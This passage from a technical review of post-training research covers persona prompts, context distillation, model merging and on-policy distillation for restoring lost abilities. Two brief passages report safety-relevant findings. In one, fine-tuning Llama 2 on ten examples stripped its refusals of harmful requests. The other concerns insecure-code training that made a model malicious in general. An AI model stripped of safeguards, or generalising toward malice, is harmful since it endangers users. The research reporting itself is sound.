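Roles made answers deeper but less clear, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in the overall score. Selected roles scored slightly higher than no role when users wanted advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain (4.40 versus 4.38), but lower when they wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation (4.32 versus 4.44). The gain on advice is tiny, and the grader may have treated longer answers and technical vocabulary as signs of depth.

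Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested more recent models on requests in which real users had assigned a role. They rewrote each request with and without the role and added instructions that a program could check, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation for three to five turns. The table shows how the role changed scores for five of the eight models, in percentage points.

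| Model | Following checkable instructions | Expert depth | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +9.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

The drop in instruction following is the most convincing result, because it was large in every model and a program did the scoring. Ji and colleagues don't isolate its cause, but professional habits of layout and wording may have displaced the format the user asked for. This is a serious drawback for an agent, whose actions have to take a fixed form. Ji and colleagues also say that personas led models to invent more details, but that effect was much smaller, at most 2.5 points, and GPT-5.4 invented slightly fewer.

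A language model scored depth and correctness using a checklist, without looking anything up. The scores also differ so much between models that a result for one is weak evidence about another. Claude gained no depth from a persona, perhaps because it already answered much as an expert would.

### Simulated experts in a model's own reasoning

RL-trained models may already do something similar without a prompt. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models reason better because they simulate a discussion between people with different personalities and expertise. The evidence comes from comparisons of reasoning text, an experiment that changed a model's internal activity, and RL training runs.

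Across 8,262 problems, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than that of the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to include a question followed by its answer, and 21 points more likely to include a switch to another point of view. Both differences allow for the greater length of R1's reasoning. Kim and colleagues also used a language model to try to identify the separate voices in each text. In the reasoning on one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptical checker and an expert at spotting analogies. When they tested this method on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, its estimates of the number of speakers correlated closely with the true numbers (0.86).

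These comparisons show only correlation, and whether reasoning contains separate voices depends heavily on how a voice is defined. Under the grading instructions, phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right" count as a conflict between perspectives, but one person checking a sum might write the same thing. The method's success on debates shows that it can count speakers when a text has several, but not that a single line of reasoning contains separate speakers.

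The second experiment provides causal evidence, but about a feature linked to surprise rather than about personas. In a small model trained on R1's outputs, Kim and colleagues found an internal feature that is active when people express surprise in conversation, as with "Oh!". Artificially strengthening it raised accuracy on Countdown from 27.1% to 54.8%, while pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the gain was specific to the surprise feature.

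Strengthening that feature also made the model check its work and abandon approaches that weren't working much more often. Kim and colleagues estimate that these and two similar habits account for about a fifth of the gain. The rest could come from simulated discussion or from other effects of the feature that they didn't measure. A simpler explanation is that the feature makes the model stop and reconsider, whether or not it simulates anyone.

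In their RL runs, Kim and colleagues rewarded a pretrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy on Countdown rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it asked itself more questions and contradicted itself more often. It also used "we" more, which they read as a sign that two personas had become aware of being a group, but mathematicians working alone also write "we". Shifts in perspective became less frequent after about step 160, when the model could reach answers with fewer of them.

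They also fine-tuned models before RL, either on dialogues between named personas or on ordinary reasoning about the same problems. After 40 steps of RL, the Qwen model reached about 38% accuracy when fine-tuned on dialogues and 28% when fine-tuned on ordinary reasoning. For a Llama model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. The Qwen model that wasn't fine-tuned before RL eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

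Dialogue clearly helped these small models learn faster, but the reason may be that it gave them more examples of checking and backtracking. Gandhi and colleagues got a similar benefit from examples of those habits without any personas. A better control would be ordinary reasoning with as much checking and backtracking as the dialogues contain. Until someone runs that comparison, the evidence is stronger for teaching a model to question its own work than for having it simulate a panel of experts.

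### Persona prompts during RL

Rollouts for the same task tend to become alike during RL, so a developer might give each one a different persona or strategy. In a shopping task, one rollout's prompt could tell the agent to search precisely and another's could tell it to read product descriptions first. Work by Luz de Araujo and Roth suggests that personas would produce more variety than rewording the same prompt. It is less certain that the variety would be useful, because a persona can also make an agent fail in new ways.

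Suppose the agent reads descriptions in only 1% of its ordinary rollouts. A group of eight then has an 8% chance of containing an example. If two of the eight rollouts carry a prompt that raises the rate to 50%, the chance is 76%. The developer still has to decide how to train on the prompted rollouts, and each option has a drawback:

- If the prompt stays in place during the update, the model learns to read descriptions when the prompt asks for it. It may or may not do so without the prompt.
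- If the developer removes the prompt and corrects for the mismatch, each prompted example of reading counts only 0.01/0.5, or one fiftieth, as much as an ordinary one. The expected weight on reading is then 6 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.08, exactly what eight ordinary rollouts would give. The agent gets a steadier signal but no stronger push.
- If the developer removes the prompt and makes no correction, the push is about 13 times as strong. The update then works more like SFT on behaviour the model rarely shows, with the greater risk of forgetting that this brings.

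The persona selection model gives a reason to take the first drawback seriously. Marks and colleagues describe "inoculation prompting", in which developers add a request for insecure code to the fine-tuning prompts. The model still learns from insecure code, but it no longer becomes malicious in general, because the request explains the behaviour. A prompt that asks the agent to act as a careful buyer could similarly explain its care, leaving the agent no more careful when the prompt is absent. Using the prompt in only some rollouts, and measuring success without it, would show whether the agent has learned to be careful without being asked.

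Self-prompting avoids part of this problem. When the model writes its own list of facts, the list is part of the rollout and receives the same advantage as the actions that follow, so RL can reinforce lists that lead to good purchases. When the developer writes a persona, RL can reinforce only the model's responses to it. But a model that writes its own prompts can also settle on one prompt for every task, as in the template collapse described earlier.

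There is little direct evidence for any of this. The closest trial mentioned so far is *PrAg-PO*, which varied the prompts during RL on mathematics but was not designed to test whether expert personas preserve knowledge. There also seems to be no controlled trial of persona prompts in agent RL that measures retention. Such a trial would need to compare persona prompts with the same number of rollouts at a higher sampling temperature, because raising the temperature is a much simpler way to get variety.

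### Training the model to work without the prompt

If a prompt improves behaviour, a developer can use context distillation to train the model to behave the same way without it. The model learns to match the token probabilities of a copy that has a persona in its prompt. SDFT does the same with a demonstration instead of a persona.

Hu and colleagues developed a selective version called PRISM. The model generates questions suited to each of 12 personas and answers each question with and without the persona. It then compares the two answers in both orders and keeps the persona's answer only if it wins both times. A small LoRA adapter is trained to produce the winning answers without the persona, and a simple classifier determines whether to switch the adapter on for each new question.

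For Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM raised the average MT-Bench score from 7.56 to 7.76 and left the MMLU score at 71.7%. A version with the adapter always on scored 7.53 on MT-Bench and 67.4% on MMLU. PRISM preserved MMLU accuracy mainly because the classifier switched the adapter on for only about 6% of those questions. It had almost no effect on the two models trained on R1's outputs, for which the classifier sent at least 97% of questions to the original model.

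PRISM trains on answers the model prefers, and a model may prefer a confident, well-organised answer to a correct one. For an agent, the developer could instead use task success to decide which behaviour to keep. If an instruction to list relevant facts leads to more correct purchases, training on the successful rollouts with the instruction removed could teach the model to list those facts unprompted. The developer should still run the same retention tests as for any other fine-tuned model, because distilling a prompt, unlike using one, changes the weights.

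### Choosing a prompt

An expert persona is worth trying when the user wants an expert's manner as well as the content, as in cautious medical advice or a professional report. Describing the reader may work as well as describing the writer, and it doesn't require the model to claim credentials. For factual questions, exact formats and plain explanations, it is better to use no persona by default. If a developer needs one, a short label seems to harm factual accuracy less than a long description.

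A recall prompt suits an agent that answers a direct question correctly but ignores the same fact during a task. For the shopping agent, the prompt could be one question about what "good in rain" implies about materials. This question does not help a model that already works out the answer in its reasoning. If the agent has a search tool, it should check recalled facts that could have changed, such as prices and product names.

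Any trial should include a prompt with irrelevant text of the same length, because the results for the models trained on R1's outputs suggest that extra text can help by itself. It should also count invalid actions separately from wrong purchases. If a persona improves the agent's choices but spoils its formatting, the developer can use the persona in a separate step to write a short brief, then give the agent the brief without the persona.

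## Restoring abilities after training

If a prompt brings back an ability that seemed lost after training, the training suppressed the ability without erasing it. Developers can often restore a suppressed ability with a different prompt or a short round of training, but they have to teach an erased ability again.

### Three tests for an erased ability

The easiest test is to rephrase the prompt or translate it into another language. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed that this might work because a fine-tuned model can misidentify the task in a prompt. Suppose the shopping agent answers 90% of general questions correctly when it treats them as questions, and none when it treats them as shopping requests. If training lowers the chance that it recognises a question from 95% to 20%, its accuracy falls from about 86% to 18%, although it has lost no facts. A translated prompt looks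 less like the training prompts, so the model may be more likely to recognise the task.

A correct answer to the new prompt shows that the model still has the fact, as long as the wording doesn't reveal the answer. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the fact is gone, because the model may always have been weaker in the second language. A developer can check this by giving the starting model the same translations. Training can also damage a model's ability in other languages, as Thede and colleagues found in a model trained on legal data.

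The second test is to sample many answers to the original prompt. One correct answer is good evidence that the ability survived if the answer would be hard to guess, such as an unusual surname, but it is nearly worthless on a multiple-choice question. Failures only set an upper limit on the success rate. Even 300 in a row suggest a rate below 1%, so they can't show whether training erased the ability or suppressed it very strongly.

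Brief retraining can reveal abilities that the other two tests miss, but it can also teach those abilities again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using invented facts. They pretrained a model on details such as the birthdays and employers of 100,000 fictional people, and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

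Zheng and colleagues retrained a copy of each checkpoint on half of the original questions about fictional people and tested it on the other half. One fictional person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so retraining could restore the habit of answering but could not supply missing facts. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the last one. Most of the facts that seemed lost had therefore survived, which the researchers call "spurious forgetting". The retraining set was large, so the experiment is better evidence that the facts survived than of how few examples it takes to recover them.

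They also reproduced a case with very little data. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples cut its score for resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and then fine-tuning it on ten refusals raised the score to about 99%. This shows that ten examples can be enough for a repair, but it is weaker evidence that the model had kept its ability to refuse, because a model might learn to refuse from ten examples even if it had never done so before.

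A skill doesn't divide into separate facts, so a useful control is to give the same retraining to a similar model that never had the skill. If that model learns it just as quickly, the first model's recovery isn't evidence that it had kept any of the skill. Failed retraining doesn't prove that the skill was lost either, since the examples or the learning rate may have been wrong.

### The Goedel-Prover-V2 case

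Goedel-Prover-V2 writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. Its developers trained Qwen3-32B with SFT on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, then with RL on Lean problems. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, found that the resulting model had almost completely stopped using tools, even when the prompt told it to use them. They fine-tuned it on 100 examples of searching a library of Lean theorems and then writing a proof.

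Scores in the table are percentages. Function calling is the main part of BFCL, and "no suitable tool" is a separate part where the model should not call any function. ProofNet and miniF2F are Lean tests, scored with 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | Function calling | No suitable tool | ProofNet | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.4 | 80.0 | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| After SFT | 4.6 | 95.8 | 21.5 | 84.0 |
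| After SFT, plus 100 examples | 83.8 | 21.7 | 25.8 | 82.0 |
| After SFT and RL | 18.1 | 91.3 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| After SFT and RL, plus 100 examples | 85.8 | 21.7 | 26.9 | 83.2 |

Chung and colleagues attribute the collapse to heavy SFT, and the scores support that explanation. The function-calling score had already fallen to 4.6% before RL began and was somewhat higher afterwards. The case therefore shows how a developer can restore an ability to an RL-trained model, but it doesn't show that RL caused the loss.

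A failed prompt is weak evidence that training has erased an ability. In this case, explicit instructions did not restore tool use, but training on 100 examples did. The best sign that the ability had survived is that the model's accuracy at choosing between several functions rose from 9.0% to 92.5%, even though the examples offered it only one tool. Training on 18,000 examples worked slightly less well than training on 100.

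The repair saved data but not much computation, because training repeated the 100 examples 128 times. That took about 50 updates, compared with about 70 for one pass through the 18,000. The result is also less striking because the training format was closer to BFCL's than the paper suggests. The paper describes the examples as containing no JSON-style function calls, but the prompt in its appendix asks for a JSON object inside XML tags. It also didn't compare the model with a similar one that had never learned to use tools.

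Neither model could make the examples on its own. Qwen3-32B could search for theorems, but only about 0.4% of its proofs passed Lean's checks. Chung and colleagues used Qwen3-32B's searches and had Goedel-Prover write the proofs, which raised the pass rate to 21%. They kept only proofs that passed and used a theorem from the search.

The repair had side effects. Every example used for the repair included a search, and the repaired model called a function in most cases where none was suitable. Chung and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the right response is not to call a function. In the version trained with RL, the miniF2F score also fell by 4.5 points, or 11 of 244 problems.

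### Merging models

Before making these examples, Chung and colleagues tried to restore tool use by merging Goedel-Prover with Qwen3-32B. The simplest form of merging takes a weighted average of every weight in two models with the same architecture:

merged weights = (1 − α) × starting weights + α × trained weights

Merging the starting and trained weights needs no further training, so a developer can try ten values of the mixing weight α by running ten evaluations. A simplified calculation shows why merging might work. Suppose the harm to old abilities grows with the square of the distance from the starting weights, and the shortfall on the new task grows with the square of the distance from the trained weights. A model merged halfway between the two then has 25% of the harm and keeps 75% of the gain.

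This approximation is reasonable only if the two models are close together. Goedel-Prover had changed a great deal, and merging failed. Chung and colleagues merged the SFT checkpoint with Qwen3-32B along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, and tested mixtures in steps of 10%. As the share of Qwen3-32B rose, the model began making tool calls again, but its success rate on proofs fell substantially, and no mixture kept both abilities.

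*CFA* (2026) found an even sharper drop in accuracy when merging a small vision-language model trained with RL to navigate. Accuracy stayed under 20% when α was 0.4 or below, although the calculation above predicts that the model would keep 64% of the gain at 0.4. The best merged model reached 71.5%, compared with 87.0% for a method that limits forgetting during training. Harmon and colleagues merged a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with its coding version and found no reduction in forgetting. They suspect that the two models' weights had moved too far apart.

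Merging has worked better between checkpoints of one run. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that SFT on reasoning raised pass@1 but quickly lowered pass@k. Averaging a late checkpoint with an early one restored almost all of the lost pass@k and raised pass@1 further. RL from the merged model also gave better results with less data. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, cites two models, one fine-tuned on animal sounds and one on robotics, that regained instruction following when merged with their original models.

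Merging can fail to restore an ability even when training has not erased it. In the experiment with fictional people, Zheng and colleagues tried a related method that subtracts some of the weight changes made during the second task. With accuracy on the new people still above 99%, the method raised accuracy on the original people only from 11% to 23%. Retraining could recover nearly all of the lost accuracy.

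Developers also merge several specialised models into one, which seems to be easier after RL than after SFT. In *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), merging with TIES, a method that reduces conflicts between the models' weight changes, lowered performance by an average of 7.1% for RL-trained models and 19% for SFT models. Simple averaging lowered it by 17% and 22%, respectively. However, *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) found that existing merging methods degrade RL-trained agents, and proposes one designed for them.

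*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents that operate simulated phone apps. Merging two specialist agents gave results statistically indistinguishable from training one agent on both kinds of task. But every RL-trained model completed only 12–16% of the tasks, and the test was too small to detect differences between them. These studies are about combining new skills, so they are only indirect evidence that merging restores old ones.

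### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own attempts to match a teacher's token probabilities. To repair a model, the developer uses the damaged model as the student and an earlier checkpoint as the teacher. Each update has four steps:

1. The student answers a batch of prompts that need the lost ability.
2. The teacher reads each answer and calculates the probability it would have given each token at that point.
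3. The developer compares the two models' probabilities for each token to get its advantage, log(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. An RL update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.79. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the advantage is +0.92. Averaged over the student's samples, the advantage is −KL(student || teacher), so training reduces this divergence. Unlike GRPO, which gives a whole rollout one advantage, distillation can penalise only the sentence where an answer went wrong. It also needs no reward program or correct answers.

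Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes such a repair. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them. It also trained some versions on general chat answers written by the original model. The table shows each version's accuracy on questions about the company and its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Company questions | IFEval |
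|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points lost on IFEval. It used only general chat prompts, yet accuracy on company questions rose by five points. The student may have already learned more about the company than it could express before its instruction following improved. The loss came from training on text rather than from RL, and it was mild, so the example doesn't show that distillation can repair the more severe fall to 45%.

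The same work gives a reason to prefer distillation to SFT on saved answers. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B on its own fresh samples, and its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate, even though such training should on average leave the model unchanged. A likely cause is that each batch is a limited sample and moves the model slightly, so the saved answers no longer match its behaviour. Distillation from a fixed teacher keeps correcting this drift. Replaying a model's own answers therefore calls for caution, although it can still do less harm than training without replay.

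Distillation is also much faster than repeating the original RL. When the company distilled an RL-trained model back into its starting model, the student matched the teacher in 7–10 times fewer steps than RL had taken. Distillation is faster because the student only has to copy a strategy that RL had to find by trial and error.

### Restoring general abilities with two teachers

A teacher that restores old abilities can also pull the student away from its new skill. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, used two teachers to prevent this. The original model taught the student on general prompts, and the specialised model taught it on prompts from the specialised domain. Because the two kinds of update usually pushed the weights in opposing directions, the researchers alternated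 three general updates with one specialised update. They also concentrated on answers where student and teacher differed most.

They tested a role-play model trained with SFT and a medical model trained with SFT followed by RL. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Role-play: general tests | Role-play: own tests | Medical: general tests | Medical: own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.4 | 30.9 | 53.4 | 48.1 |
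| Specialised | 30.9 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 54.5 |
| Ordinary distillation from both teachers | 43.8 | 42.9 | 42.3 | 54.8 |
| Their method | 49.1 | 45.0 | 45.8 | 54.7 |

Their method recovered 81% of the general ability that the role-play model had lost, but only 39% for the medical model. Both models kept their specialised skills. The medical model's IFEval score had fallen from 84.7% to 49.0% and recovered to only 59.9%. RL may have made the medical model's losses harder to reverse, but the two models also differed in size, speciality and original model. Because the original model's training data were unknown, the method used public general prompts, which may have missed some of what the medical model had lost.

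*Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses the same problem by filtering individual tokens. It keeps only updates that agree with the teacher's judgement after allowing for the teacher's uncertainty. Some large developers routinely distil between training stages. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 used distillation to combine or recover abilities that had declined between stages. The developers of MAI-Thinking-1 instead combined its specialists through SFT on their reasoning, according to RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*.

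It is also possible to repair a model without changing its weights. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, attach a small network, about 0.13% of the model's size, that corrects its final internal state:

repaired state = trained model's state + g × correction

The gate g depends on the prompt and lies between 0 and 1. It should be close to 1 for general prompts and close to 0 for specialised ones, so that the trained model behaves as before on specialised prompts. A second network, which learned from repairs to other models, generates the correction for a new model without further training. On three specialities this network had not seen, repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' general scores and kept 99.5% of their specialised scores. The specialised models had been fine-tuned with LoRA, so nobody yet knows how well this would work after a long RL run.

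### Earlier checkpoints as teachers

A model can also lose abilities that it gained during RL. The starting model lacks these abilities, so it can't serve as the teacher for restoring them. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) use checkpoints from the same run as teachers instead. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to answer questions with a search tool, and saved 100 checkpoints over 500 steps. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 validation tasks, but 4,553 tasks, or 62% more, were each solved by at least three checkpoints.

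Agentic-OPD starts with the checkpoint that has the best validation score as the student. It repeatedly picks as teacher the checkpoint that solves the most tasks the student currently fails, with extra weight for tasks that earlier teachers did not cover. Student and teacher then attempt the same training tasks. The student learns only from its own failed attempts, and only on tasks where the teacher succeeds more often. The restriction to these tasks matters because most of the teachers are worse than the student overall.

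Average accuracy on seven question-answering tests rose by 2.8, 7.4 and 2.6 points for three Qwen models. On WebShop, the rate of fully correct purchases rose from 63.0% to 66.0%. On ALFWorld, the overall success rate rose from 88.5% to 91.0%, but success at heating objects fell from 96.0% to 92.0%.

Filtering which teachers and attempts the model learned from mattered. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 42.1% after GRPO, 45.4% after the full method, and 42.7% after the method without these filters. The best form of merging without further training reached 43.7%, and a method that alternated merging with more RL reached 45.0%. Much of the benefit may therefore be available from other ways of continuing training with old checkpoints.

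It is less clear that the gains came from recovering forgotten abilities. In one run, Bian and colleagues tracked 2,000 validation questions and found that the student regained the ability to answer 60 but lost it for 45 others. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 17% of the time. The test-set improvements are better evidence that the method helps, but they don't show why it helps.

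### How much of the union is chance

Luck inflates the number of tasks that at least one checkpoint solves, just as it inflates a model's best score. Requiring at least three checkpoints to solve a task reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. If each of 100 checkpoints independently has a 5% chance of solving a task, there is an 88% chance that at least three will solve it.

Chance alone could produce both of the main figures. Suppose a model always solves 2,703 tasks, solves each of another 2,098 with a probability of 5%, and never solves the rest. A checkpoint would solve about 2,808 tasks on average, and about 4,553 tasks would be solved by at least three of the 100 checkpoints, even though the model's abilities never changed. Real checkpoints are not independent, and Bian and colleagues used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. But small changes in the weights can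 still change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure forgetting.

A fairer comparison gives the final checkpoint as many attempts as all the checkpoints together. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO on mathematics. Each problem got 64 samples, either all from the final checkpoint or divided between eight checkpoints. Dividing them raised the share of problems solved at least once by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC and 4 on AIME 2025. Extra attempts can't explain these gains, so the final checkpoint had probably lost some solutions. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 19 points is about six of them.

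The other measure, the share of questions that any checkpoint answered correctly, is more easily inflated by lucky guesses. On GPQA, a four-option science test, the same model scored 33.8% at the end of training, but at least one of eight checkpoints was right on 74.7% of questions. Eight random guesses per question would include the correct answer even more often. The corresponding figures on OlympiadBench, 39.7% and 58.7%, are more informative because its answers are much harder to guess.

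The order of successes also helps distinguish forgotten tasks from lucky successes. A model that learns a task and then forgets it should solve it at several neighbouring checkpoints and then stop, while lucky successes should be scattered. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task at each of 100 checkpoints, the chance of three successes in a row anywhere in the run is only about 1%. Developers can therefore identify forgotten tasks more reliably by requiring consecutive successes, then confirm them by sampling the final checkpoint repeatedly.

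### An order of repair

The starting checkpoint still has everything the model knew before RL, so a developer who keeps it can recover even knowledge that training erased from the new model. It makes sense to try the cheapest repairs first:

1. Change the prompt, or send the affected requests to the starting model. Neither option changes any weights, but the second requires running two models.
2. Look for an earlier checkpoint that kept the ability and does almost as well on the new task.
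3. Merge the trained model with the starting model or an early checkpoint, and test several values of α. This is most likely to work if training moved the weights only a little.
4. Fine-tune on about a hundred good examples of the lost ability, along with examples of when not to use it.
5. Use on-policy distillation, with the starting model as teacher on general prompts and the trained model as teacher on the new task.
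6. Repeat the RL run from an earlier checkpoint, with replay from the start.

If training has erased a fact, the student may need SFT on the starting model's correct answers before distillation, because distillation, like RL, can't reinforce an answer the student never produces. If the agent could easily look up the fact, a search tool may be simpler.

Every repair after the first step can damage the new skill, so the developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable. The repaired model should then attempt the same new-task problems as before, under the same settings. The uncertainty in the change in accuracy is roughly:

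standard error = √(share of answers that changed / number of problems)

If a test has 500 problems and 10% of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error of the change in score is 1.4 points. A repaired model whose score is unchanged could still have lost almost 3 points. Ruling out a loss of more than 1 point would take about 4,000 problems, or repeated attempts at a smaller number.

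The tests should also cover behaviour close to the restored ability, where Goedel-Prover's repair did the most harm. If the developer has taught the shopping agent to read product descriptions again, the tests should check that the agent still buys promptly when the first result clearly fits. The questions that test the restored ability should not appear in the repair data, and at least some should use a different format. The developer should keep the checkpoint from before the repair, in case users find a loss that the tests missed.
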